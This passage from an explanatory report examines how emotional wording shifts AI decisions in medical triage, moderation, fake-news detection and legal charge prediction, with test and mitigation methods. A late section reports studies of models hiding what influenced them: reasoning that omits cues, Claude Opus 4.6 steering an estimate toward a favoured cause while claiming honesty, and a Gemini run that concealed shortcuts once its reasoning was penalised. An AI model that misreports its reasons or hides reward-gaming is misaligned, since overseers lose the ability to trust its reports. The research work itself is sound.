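Here *a* and *b* are the yes-or-no answers to the two versions. The researchers read high mutual information as a sign of stable decisions, but it also depends on how often the answer is "yes". A model that tells 2% of patients to manage at home and never changes its answer would score only 0.10. Students who give this advice to 40% of patients and change their answer for one patient in ten would score 0.35. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home, so they would have scored badly on that question even if they had been perfectly consistent. Flip rates would have allowed a fairer comparison.

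### Anxious patients with the same symptoms

Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing*, come closer to isolating the effect of distress. They phrased each of 30 physician-written cases in three ways, then varied details of the referral, such as how it described the patient, while keeping the clinical information the same. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attributed the symptoms to psychological causes 4.5% of the time at baseline and 13.1% of the time when the referral described the patient as anxious.

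Here, mentioning anxiety made the illness look less physical, so a patient with inflamed joints could be treated for stress. Anxiety can be evidence of a psychological cause. The increase multiplies the odds of such a cause by 3.2, which would be justified if referrals mentioned anxiety about 3.2 times as often for patients with psychological causes as for patients with physical ones. This seems doubtful in rheumatology, since people with a painful, undiagnosed disease have good reason to be anxious.

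A dismissive comment from the referring clinician also changed the models' judgements, mainly by lowering the urgency they assigned. The patient's race, income and language barriers had no detectable effect.

Reassurance from relatives can work in a similar way. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without such a comment, although the symptoms were the same. The comments had no significant effect in clear cases, as one would expect if they shift the score modestly, which matters only near a threshold. Of the 32 changed recommendations, 30 were within the range that physicians considered acceptable. A relative's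 opinion is also some evidence, though weak, of how ill someone looks, so a small shift may be reasonable.

For some medical decisions, the best advice can depend on the patient's feelings as well as the clinical facts. Doctors can treat an unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, or monitor it, and both choices carry risks. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) presented 67 real cases to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in the patient's voice. The account was neutral or ended with the patient expressing anxiety about the treatment or about leaving the aneurysm untreated. The researchers compared the models' answers with the decisions of a hospital's panel of specialists.

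Fear of treatment had its clearest effect on Claude. In ten cases, Claude switched from recommending treatment to giving no definite recommendation, and it never switched the other way. Narayan and colleagues call this "algorithmic risk aversion" and attribute it to Anthropic's training method, although they did not test that explanation. Giving no definite recommendation may also be sensible. The size and shape of an aneurysm help determine the risk, but when two options are close, a patient's fear of surgery is a reason to discuss the choice further. The panel's decisions don't show whether Claude was right, because the panel made them before the researchers added the fear to the cases.

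Among the definite recommendations, anxiety moved 10 towards the panel's decision and 18 away from it. This is weak evidence for the drift away from expert opinion that the researchers see, because a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five if each change were equally likely to go either way. A switch from one wrong treatment to another also counts as a move away. Retelling the case in the patient's voice without emotion had a larger effect, changing 38 recommendations across three comparisons, while anxiety changed 28 across six.

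### Calm descriptions of danger

A model that treats emotional wording as a sign of danger can also miss danger when the wording is calm. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposed system for emergency calls from speakers with Caribbean accents, trained professionals and composed bystanders often report critical emergencies without audible stress. The system therefore scores the stress in a caller's voice separately from the content of the call. A calm report of many casualties would get priority for its content, and a caller with a minor problem would not get priority just for sounding upset.

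ChatGPT Health has a safety banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only the patient's history and symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Those results were irrelevant to the patient's suicidal thought, which should have determined whether the banner appeared.

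The researchers then tried further cases, bringing the total to 14 versions, and only four triggered the banner. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not worked out a method than for patients who had. The researchers did not vary the emotional tone, so the test cannot show whether desperate wording would have made the banner appear more often. It does show that the text around a dangerous statement can determine whether it triggers a safety feature.

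### Anger and abuse in content moderation

Online platforms use similar classifiers to find posts that break their rules. A typical rule against hate speech bans attacks on people because of a characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, and a rule against threats bans statements of intent to harm someone. Neither rule mentions anger or swearing, but abusive posts contain a lot of both, so a classifier trained on labelled posts can learn to flag anger and swearing instead of attacks and threats.

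A post might politely suggest that families of a certain religion should not be allowed to live in the town, and a neighbour might reply, "Leave them the hell alone, you disgusting bully." The post attacks people for their religion, while the reply is rude to one person because of what that person wrote.

A classifier that learns to associate angry language with violations can flag angry posts that break no rules and miss calm posts that do. Suppose 60% of the rule-breaking posts in the training data contain angry language, compared with 15% of the others. Angry language then adds log(0.60/0.15) = 1.39 to the log-odds of a violation, and its absence subtracts 0.75.

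| Post | Probability from content alone | Probability with the tone included |
|---|---|---|
| Polite attack on a religion | 65% | 47% |
| Angry reply to the attack | 25% | 57% |

With a threshold of 50%, the platform removes the reply and keeps the attack. Because the reply now has the higher score, any threshold low enough to catch the attack also catches the reply. People who argue with abusers or are targets of abuse are likely to write angrily, so this error affects the people the rule is meant to protect.

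Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built *HateCheck*, an early test suite for such mistakes. It covers 29 kinds of content, including harmless swearing and posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. The classifiers they tested were too sensitive to particular words and often flagged the condemnations. These cases should be decided by whether the writer endorses the attack, but the classifiers responded to the hostile language in the quotation.

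This test differs from the medical experiments, which tried to change the style while keeping the facts fixed. A condemnation keeps the hostile words but reverses the writer's position, so the classifier's answer should change. A model can fail this test even if adding a swear word to an innocent post doesn't change its answer. The classifiers from 2021 were also much weaker than current language models, which are better at recognising a quotation, so the old error rates are weak evidence about moderation today.

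As in law, how much anger should count depends on the rule. If a children's website bans all swearing, the swear word itself is the violation. Real anger can help distinguish a threat such as "I'll kill him" from a joke between friends. Under a rule against attacks on religious groups, anger at a bully should not count at all.

### Emotional language and fake news

Whether an article is fake news depends on whether its claims are true. A report of an assault, as in Andy's case, states the punch and the injury, but a news article usually doesn't contain the evidence that would prove it true or false. A detector that reads only the article, and can't check the claims against other sources or its own knowledge, has little except style to go on. Fabricated stories are often sensational, so emotional language can become one of its main cues.

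In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested fake news detectors by having language models change the sentiment of news articles. The detectors' performance fell substantially. They tended to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake, regardless of whether the articles were true. Such detectors could therefore miss a calmly written fabrication and flag a true but distraught account of a disaster.

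An earlier experiment by Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, changed style more broadly. It used a language model to make fabricated stories read like reports from reputable publishers, which reduced the F1 score of leading text-based fake-news detectors by up to 38%. A publisher's style includes vocabulary, structure and the way it cites sources, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of emotion.

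Both experiments depend on the rewritten article making the same claims as the original, which is harder to ensure for a whole article than for a single added sentence. Changing "officials are reviewing the figures" to "panicked officials are scrambling to explain the figures" makes the article more emotional, but it also adds the claim that the officials panicked. If they did not, a detector that now labels the article false is at least partly right.

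## How the shortcut fails on new cases, and how to test for it

Fake news detectors that rely on emotional style become less accurate when someone rewrites the articles. A charge prediction model that relies on anger words has the same weakness. A simple example shows how much accuracy it can lose and whose cases it gets wrong.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 reports, half describing an assault and half a lesser offence. In 800 of them the conduct is clear, and the model is always right. In the other 200 the conduct is unclear, perhaps because witnesses disagree about whether Andy punched Bob or only pushed him. For these, the model answers "assault" if the report contains anger words and the lesser offence otherwise. Anger words appear in 80% of the assault reports and 20% of the others, in clear and unclear cases alike.

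Of the 200 unclear reports, 100 describe assaults and 100 describe lesser offences. Anger words appear in 80 of the assault reports and in only 20 of the others. By following the anger words, the model gets 160 of the 200 right, and its overall accuracy is 96%. A model that ignored the anger words and guessed in the unclear cases would get about 100 of them right, for an overall accuracy of about 90%.

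The table shows what happens when the writing changes but the conduct stays the same.

| Reports with anger words | Accuracy | Unclear lesser offences called assault | Unclear assaults called lesser offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of assaults, 20% of others (as in training) | 96% | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 20% of assaults, 80% of others | 84% | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| None | 90% | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
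| All | 90% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

If a share *s* of the assault reports and a share *t* of the others contain anger words, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9 + 0.1\,(s - t)$$

The cue helps the model while anger words are more common in assault reports than in other reports, but leads it to wrong judgements if that pattern reverses. The pattern can reverse without any change in how people behave. For example, police might stop recording feelings in serious cases because prosecutors want bare facts, but keep recording them in minor cases to explain why they only gave a warning.

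### What a good test score hides

A developer who tests the model on more reports from the same courts will measure an accuracy of 96%. A model that understood the conduct in 92% of the reports and guessed in the rest would get the same score, so the test cannot distinguish the two, even though the second model would keep that score in every row of the table. The test also favours the shortcut, because the first model's accuracy would fall to 90% if the developer stopped it from using the anger words.

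Checking the model's confidence doesn't show whether the shortcut is failing. In the training data, 80% of the unclear reports with anger words describe assaults, so a well-trained model will give these reports an 80% probability of describing assault. If the association reverses in new cases, the model will be just as confident but right only 20% of the time.

The errors are also concentrated among people whose reports contain anger words. Of the 500 people who committed the lesser offence, 100 have such reports, and the model wrongly labels 20 of them as guilty of assault. It makes no mistakes about the other 400. Guessing would produce an error rate of about 10% in both groups, so the shortcut doubles the rate in the first group and reduces it to zero in the second. If officers more readily describe members of some ethnic group as angry, that group will suffer more of the errors. Attackers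 whose reports contain no anger words benefit, because the model labels every unclear case among them as the lesser offence.

Whoever writes the report can therefore steer the result. An officer who wants an assault charge can add "in his anger" to an unclear report, and a defence lawyer who gets the phrase deleted can reverse the effect. Neither has to lie about the punch, and Andy may really have been angry. The result can also be steered unintentionally. If a police force adopts software that rewrites reports in neutral language, the model will miss every assault that is unclear from the report.

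Real models rarely follow such a strict rule, so the example describes only their borderline cases, where anger words can change the answer.

### Models that have never seen an innocent defendant

In the example, everyone had committed one of two offences. In reality some suspects have committed none, but models trained on convictions have no examples of this. They learn only the first factor on the right:

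$$P(\text{assault} \mid \text{report}) = P(\text{assault} \mid \text{report, some offence}) \times P(\text{some offence} \mid \text{report})$$

Suppose Andy and Bob shout at each other and go home. A model that has to choose a charge might give assault 70% and a public order offence 30%. If the chance that Andy committed any offence is 5%, the correct probability of assault is 3.5% (70% of 5%). With no conduct to base the choice on, the model may depend largely on the anger words.

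An and colleagues tested this weakness in 2022. They added 462 innocent cases to a standard collection of Chinese convictions and used half of them for training. The five models they tested were then 82% to 91% accurate. Under the Four Elements Theory, a crime requires a person who can be held responsible, harm to something the law protects, harmful conduct, and intent or negligence. The researchers removed every sentence about one of these elements from each of 685 reports, so that the remaining text no longer established a crime.

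The models mostly named the same charge after sentences were removed from a case. Lawformer, the most accurate model, kept its charge in 92% of cases without the sentences about the person, 88% without those about the mental state, 84% without those about the harm and 71% without those about the conduct. The model most affected by removing the conduct sentences still kept its charge in 57% of cases.

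The figures for conduct are the most worrying because they suggest that the people, the setting and the wording can lead a model to uphold a charge even when the report omits the conduct. But a missing sentence is not evidence of innocence, and a model can reasonably assume that a defendant is an adult if the report omits their age. Some of the remaining sentences may also have hinted at the missing conduct.

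*Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by adding facts that ruled out a crime. Its benchmark, LJPIV, contains equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases. A language model created the innocent ones by editing real convictions, and legal annotators checked and corrected samples over five rounds. In one case, the edit reduced the amount of illegally felled timber to 3 cubic metres, below the 10 required for the offence. In others, the defendant acted in self-defence or was too young to be criminally responsible.

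DISC-LawLLM, the best of the three Chinese legal models tested, was right in 61% of the guilty cases and none of the innocent ones. The general-purpose model Qwen2-7B had an overall accuracy of 30% when simply asked for a verdict, and 51% when the researchers asked separately about the charge, any justification, and the defendant's capacity for responsibility. Its accuracy reached 87% after further training on similar edited cases.

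The 87% may overstate the improvement. The same editing process produced the innocent cases for training and testing, so the model may have learned to recognise edited text. Qwen2's results on 80 cases from a different collection raise a similar doubt. After training without the three questions, its accuracy on those cases was 52.5%, but its macro-F1 was only 8 out of 100. Always answering "innocent" would give 50% accuracy, so the training may largely have replaced one default answer with another.

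These models have at most 13 billion parameters, and current ones probably do better. But a test of emotional wording still needs cases where an angry person is innocent. For example, Bob might attack Andy with a bottle, and Andy might furiously push him away. If a model acquits Andy when he is described as calm but not when he is described as angry, it is using anger as a shortcut for guilt. A test made up only of guilty people can't reveal this.

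### The same accuracy with different answers

In the last two rows of the table, the model is 90% accurate whether none or all of the reports contain anger words. But adding the words changes its answers in 200 of the 1,000 cases, correcting its answers on 100 unclear assaults and making it wrong on 100 unclear lesser offences.

The 2025 robustness benchmark *JUDICIOUS*, by Dai and Lin, shows how this can happen, although it varies details about the defendant instead of emotional wording. They collected 550 cases covering 11 charges, taking 55 from real sources and having language models write the rest. They then made 13 altered versions of each case, 7,150 in total, by adding details of the defendant's age, wealth, gender, sexual orientation or appearance. These details should not affect the charge, but some could evoke sympathy, such as a flood destroying a poor defendant's home and crops.

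For the six models they tested, the share of correct charges changed by four percentage points or less in all but one comparison. Dai and Lin also measured how well the answers to the original and altered cases agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases in which the two answers fall into the same category, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an added detail makes 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. Its accuracy is still 70%. But if we classify the answers only as right or wrong, $P_o$ is 0.70 and $P_e$ is 0.58, so kappa is 0.29.

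Adding that the defendant was poor raised DISC-LawLLM's share of correct charges by only 2.2 points, but kappa was 0.53. For a Chinese version of Llama 2, kappa was between 0.16 and 0.27 for every detail, even an average appearance. This model probably changes many of its answers after any edit. Dai and Lin don't report how often the models changed their answers when given the same case again or a paraphrase of it, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement the details caused.

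The exception was Lawyer-LLaMA, whose share of correct charges fell by 57 points when the defendant was attractive. The model may have stopped naming charges, which would explain its extremely lenient bias score, because the benchmark counts an answer without a recognisable charge as lenient.

### A test with paired edits

A better test compares a model's answers to different versions of the same case and measures the ordinary noise in those answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version for hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model suggests features that might affect a decision, and another adds or removes each feature in up to 2,500 applications. The researchers then compare the decisions on the two versions.

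In one study, two Gemma 3 models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the writing was formal. To check their method for detecting such biases, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and always identified the right direction.

For emotional wording in case reports, the test needs several kinds of edits:

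| Edit | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant emotion | "In his anger Andy punched Bob" | No change in the charge |
| Neutral paraphrase of similar length | "At that point Andy punched Bob" | No change in the charge |
| Relevant emotion | In England, Andy kills Bob after learning that Bob murdered his brother. He does so calmly in one version and after losing self-control in the other. | Manslaughter becomes more likely in the second version |
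| Different conduct | Andy shouts at Bob but doesn't touch him | Assault becomes much less likely |

The neutral paraphrases measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing relevant changes. Repeating the question with the unedited report helps separate the effect of rewording from random variation between runs. Edits involving relevant emotions detect a model that ignores every feeling, which would do perfectly on the first two kinds of edits but could not apply the law on loss of control.

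Lawyers should check every pair, ideally without seeing the model's answers, because an edit can change the conduct as well as the tone, as when "punched" becomes "beat savagely". Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model look for such side effects, and it rejected 42% of the proposed features.

Each kind of edit should also use several wordings. An and colleagues edited 200 reports of forcible seizure, which is similar to snatching, to describe robbery. Adding a knife or a baton should have had the same legal effect, but the language model BERT kept the old charge in 14.5% of the cases with a knife and 88% of those with a baton, a rarer weapon. It had apparently learned a common phrase instead of the rule about weapons. A model could similarly respond to "in his anger" but not to "beside himself", so testing only one phrase could be misleading.

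The mean change in log-odds shows how much the emotional wording affects the score:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\text{angry}_i) - \ell(\text{neutral}_i)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the log-odds of assault and *n* is the number of reports. If the anger is irrelevant, this measure should be close to zero. Unlike the interaction scores in the assault audit, it compares complete reports that a court could plausibly receive. It also detects shifts in ℓ in clear cases, where the answer doesn't change.

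Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. A tester can instead ask the same question *m* times in separate chats and count the number of times *k* that the model answers "assault". The log-odds are then approximately

$$\ell \approx \log\frac{k + 0.5}{m - k + 0.5}$$

Adding one half to each count keeps the log-odds finite when the model always gives the same answer. If the number of "assault" answers rises from 10 to 14 out of 20 runs, the log-odds rise by 0.80. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate for one report, but the errors largely average out over several hundred reports.

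The flip rate depends on how many borderline cases the test contains, so testers should choose reports that resemble those the model will receive, or else give the results for borderline cases separately. In the worked example, the overall flip rate is 20%, but adding anger words to reports that had none changes the answer in all of the borderline cases and none of the clear ones.

Results by subgroup can also reveal opposite shifts that cancel out in the average. Useful criteria for grouping cases include the correct charge, how clear the conduct is, whose emotion the report describes, and the defendant's ethnicity or dialect. Results from small subgroups need caution because a large effect may be due to chance.

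### Comparing the two directions of flips

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 reports in which anger is legally irrelevant. The researcher compares each original with a neutral paraphrase and with a version containing anger words, and gets these results:

| Edit | Flips to assault | Flips away from assault | Flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | 16 | 14 | 3.0% | +0.2 points |
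| Anger words | 52 | 18 | 7.0% | +3.4 points |

If anger words only added noise, the flips should go about equally often in each direction. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, checks whether the split is too uneven for that. If *b* answers flip to assault and *c* flip away from it, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The test leaves out reports that got the same answer on both versions, because they don't show a shift in either direction. For the anger words, the result is (52 − 18)²/70 = 16.5. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 20,000 tests. For the paraphrases, the result is 4/30 = 0.13, which is consistent with chance.

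The flip rate measures how often the words change a decision, whether or not the changes mostly go one way. If the anger words had caused 35 flips each way, McNemar's test would give zero, but the flip rate would still be 7%, compared with 3% for the paraphrases. The words would therefore be changing more decisions than ordinary rewording does. Perhaps they make a judgement of assault more likely in some kinds of cases and less likely in others, which comparing subgroups might show.

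A researcher who tests many emotional words will eventually find an uneven split by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of features tested. With ten words, a result would need a probability below 0.5%, and the example above would easily pass.

A significant result still doesn't show that the effect is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that some of the factors they detect may be legitimate criteria. In the legal test, the lawyers have to decide which factors are legitimate, and label the cases accordingly, before anyone runs the model. Otherwise it is tempting to justify whatever the model does.

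### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Models often leave out what influenced them when they explain their reasoning, so reading that reasoning is not a reliable substitute for testing thousands of edited reports. A model might write that Andy punched Bob and put him in a coma, and never mention anger, even if the anger affected its judgement.

In the loan experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application associated them with a minority religion instead of a majority one. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It mentioned religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. This figure isn't typical, because the method reports only factors that the model mentions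 less than 30% of the time. But the experiment shows how the word "viciously" could influence a model that appears to discuss only the injury.

Other researchers have planted hints in multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mention a hint in their reasoning when it changes their answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found 10,276 answers that had changed to match a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of those answers, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

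The rate depends heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, 54% of those that cited an expert's opinion, and 36% of those that referred to the model's own earlier answer. The rate also depends on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75% in Young's experiment, which used more explicit hints and classified the reasoning differently.

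The final answer, which users see, is even less informative than the reasoning text. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to choose one option, so many may have left out the hint only because they gave a short answer.

Suppose anger words change a model's answer in 10% of reports, and the model never cites anger when it had no effect. If the model cites anger in 69.7% of the cases where it changed the answer, then finding no mention of anger in the reasoning lowers the probability that it changed the answer from 10% to 3.3%. If the model cites anger in only 12.4% of those cases, the probability falls only to 8.9%. It is worth investigating when a model cites anger as a reason, but the lack of a mention may be very weak evidence that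 anger had no effect.

Emotional words in a case report may be less likely than planted hints to appear in a model's reasoning, because they don't suggest an answer directly. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a similar difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open models for views on contested questions, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied information about the user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. The information either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails.

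All 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they had decided to follow the preference when they had to infer it, and when it came from a document rather than a message. The gap between messages and documents ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A system that retrieves police reports would also receive emotional cues through documents, usually without any statement of what they imply. However, Gema and colleagues looked for an explicit decision to adapt the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

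A model's reasoning can also include denials of an influence on its answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started with 54 million and revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that its estimate was honest. Some Qwen models openly discussed aiming for an estimate that would benefit the good cause.

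Betley and colleagues note that planted hints have become less useful for testing recent models, which often ignore them. They still found undisclosed influences in all the leading models they tested. Those influences came from the models' apparent values, not from emotional wording, but similarly, a model that writes "I should set aside the emotional language" in its legal reasoning may not have done so. When GPT-4o dismissed the sympathetic facts in the war crimes appeal, the best evidence that those facts hadn't affected its decisions was that it decided the same way for both defendants.

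Training can make the reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These shortcuts were ways of gaming a task and were not responses to emotional wording.

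*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not produce a released model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

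If a developer penalised a legal model for citing a defendant's anger, the model might similarly stop mentioning anger in its reasoning while its verdicts still depended on it. Comparing the verdicts on paired edits could detect this, because the comparison doesn't rely on the model's explanation.

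## Ways to reduce the shortcut

Developers can use paired edits to train a model as well as to test it. They can also change the model's internal workings, the text it reads or the steps it follows. Researchers have hardly tested these remedies on emotional wording in legal cases, so most of the evidence comes from related problems.

### Training on paired edits

In the earlier training example, anger words appeared in 40% of the assault reports and 20% of the others. Suppose a developer writes a second version of every report, adding anger words if the original had none and deleting them if it had any, while keeping the label. Anger words now appear in exactly half of the reports with each label, so their presence changes the log-odds by log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and no longer helps the model predict the label. Training therefore moves their weight to zero.

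Deleting the emotional words from the training reports would be simpler than making paired edits, and Watson and colleagues lost little accuracy when they deleted giveaway phrases. But a language model may already have learned from ordinary text to associate anger with guilt. Unlike deletion, paired edits train against that association.

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) argues for pairs on theoretical grounds. If the link between a cue and the label can change in any way, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is the one that would be best if the cue and the label were unrelated. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, a model that ignores anger words is right about 90% of the time however people write, while one that follows them in unclear cases can score anywhere from 80% to 100%. The model that ignores anger words is less accurate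 on reports from the original courts.

The edits must also leave the conduct unchanged. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives a language model sensible rules for rewording claims: do not add or remove facts, keep the time frame, and make sure both versions answer the same question. But for emotional versions, it tells the model to use emotional language "to alter the main claim", which seems to conflict with those rules. Lawyers would still have to check the results.

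Adding pairs for one emotion may not stop the model from relying on others. Suppose "anger" and "hatred" always appear together in the original reports. Both words then predict assault equally well, so the model may split the weight of 0.981 between them. If the developer adds pairs that differ only in "anger", the weight on "anger" falls to zero and the weight on "hatred" rises to 0.981. The model would pass a test with "anger", but a report containing both words would push it towards assault as strongly as before.

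Emotions can also have opposite effects, as remorse and anger did on the moral ratings that Saim and Jiang collected. Their seven models differed more in their responses to negative emotions than to positive ones. The average difference between two models' distributions of rating shifts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, was 0.41 for negative emotions and 0.32 for positive ones. A set of pairs that fixes one model's weaknesses may therefore miss another's.

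### Pairs that change the answer

Much of the research on such training uses edits that change the correct answer, for example from "Andy punched Bob" to "Andy shouted at Bob". These pairs show the model which facts matter, but everything the editor left unchanged appears with both labels. Joshi and He (2021) showed in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that this can stop a model from learning other useful features and can make existing shortcuts worse. A legal model might learn to look for "punched" and pay too little attention to the injury.

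Early results elsewhere were also discouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Edited pairs worked no better on new kinds of examples than a similar amount of ordinary data, and could work worse. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), training on counterexamples to a shortcut helped models with similar examples but did not generally lead them to use better features. More varied edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), models trained on them classified sentiment in new kinds of text better than models trained on minimal edits.

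Those models were much weaker than current ones, but a recent legal experiment had a similar result. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases that differ in one decisive fact, so that the charge holds in only one version. After training on these pairs, Qwen3-8B scored a macro-F1 of 98.9 out of 100 on new pairs of the same kind. But on cases from another collection, with varying amounts of evidence, it upheld 96.5% of the charges that the evidence did not support, up from 63% before the training.

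The trained model judged 51% of those cases correctly. Half of the charges were well supported, so always answering "guilty" would have scored 50%. The model tended to uphold charges even when the text contained only the accusation. It had probably learned something about how the researchers constructed the pairs, and a model trained on angry and neutral versions could do the same.

### Giving the exceptions more weight

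A developer can also keep the original reports and change how much each one counts in training. A model that relies on anger words is most likely to misjudge assaults without them and other incidents with them. These weights make anger words equally common under both labels, at 30%:

| Reports | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault, anger words | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Assault, no anger words | 300 | 1.17 | 350 |
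| Other, anger words | 100 | 1.50 | 150 |
| Other, no anger words | 400 | 0.88 | 350 |

Reweighting doesn't involve editing the reports, so it can't change the facts by accident. But somebody has to identify each cue in advance, and each additional cue doubles the number of groups. Ten emotional words produce 2,048 groups, many of which would contain no reports. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, also consider reweighting hard to apply to the wording of case facts.

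The developer could instead train a second model that gives more weight to the reports a first model gets wrong. This requires no list of emotional words, but some of those reports will have unclear facts or mistaken verdicts, and the second model would also learn more from the mistaken verdicts.

### Training with reliability scores

In their audit of legal models, Chen and colleagues make several proposals based on the reliable share, which measures how much of a model's score comes from legally relevant phrases. They suggest giving more weight to reports that the model judges correctly but with a low reliable share, and writing new training cases that target the phrases a model misuses. They also suggest adding the reliable share to the reward in reinforcement learning, and training two models together while penalising differences between their interactions. They tested none of these proposals,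 and nobody else appears to have tested them either.

The weighting proposal could even strengthen the shortcut. If the model already judges an assault report with anger words correctly, *y* is 1 and *p* is slightly below 1, so the slope from that training example, (*p* − *y*)*a*, is negative. Training on the report therefore increases the weight of the anger words, and counting the report more heavily increases it further. Counting reports more heavily would help only if the developer also added reports that break the link between anger and assault.

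Rewarding a high reliable share would at least target the model's reasons, but the share is a poor measure of a word's full effect and takes a lot of work to calculate. With ten phrases per report, scoring 10,000 reports once requires about 10 million runs and labels for 100,000 phrases, and the scores become outdated as the model changes. Penalising differences between two models would miss any shortcut they share.

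A simpler option is to penalise the effect of the wording directly:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + c\,\big[\ell(\text{angry}) - \ell(\text{neutral})\big]^2$$

Here ℓ is the log-odds of assault and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. This takes two runs per report instead of 1,024, and it targets whether the anger words change Andy's score, which is what matters to him. But it covers only the emotions in the pairs, and the developer must leave out cases where the emotion is legally relevant.

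### Directing the model's attention

Other researchers have changed how a model processes the text. In most language models, a mechanism called attention determines how much each word's representation draws on every other word. In *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues modified this mechanism in Legal-BERT, a legal text classifier from 2020.

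Their work was partly a response to a worrying result. They masked words in legal documents one at a time and recorded how much the score for the correct answer fell. When Legal-BERT received only the 5% of words with the largest effects, it kept 92.13% of its original performance. The most common of these included "the", "of" and full stops. In one case, masking a single square bracket reversed the prediction.

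The 92.13% doesn't show that Legal-BERT ignores the facts. The researchers selected words by their effect on the correct answer, so the selection revealed information about that answer. Words like "the" topped the list, but they would also top a list of 5% of the words picked at random. The selected words had much the same frequency distribution as the training text.

To direct attention towards the facts, the researchers used a tool that extracts simple statements, such as "the applicant received a supplement". They treated pairs of words from these statements as potentially causal and adjusted the attention score *S* of every pair:

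$$S' = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,S A$$

*A* is 1 for potentially causal pairs and 0 for all others, and α is between 0 and 1. The score *S* of a potentially causal pair stays the same, while the score of any other pair shrinks to α*S*.

Macro-F1 rose from 66.0 to 68.5 on one set of human rights cases, from 75.2 to 76.0 on another, and from 81.9 to 83.5 on contract clauses. Some of the improvement may not be due to the attention mechanism, because the new system also had a second encoder that read the extracted statements, and the version listed as lacking causal attention has exactly the same scores as the original Legal-BERT.

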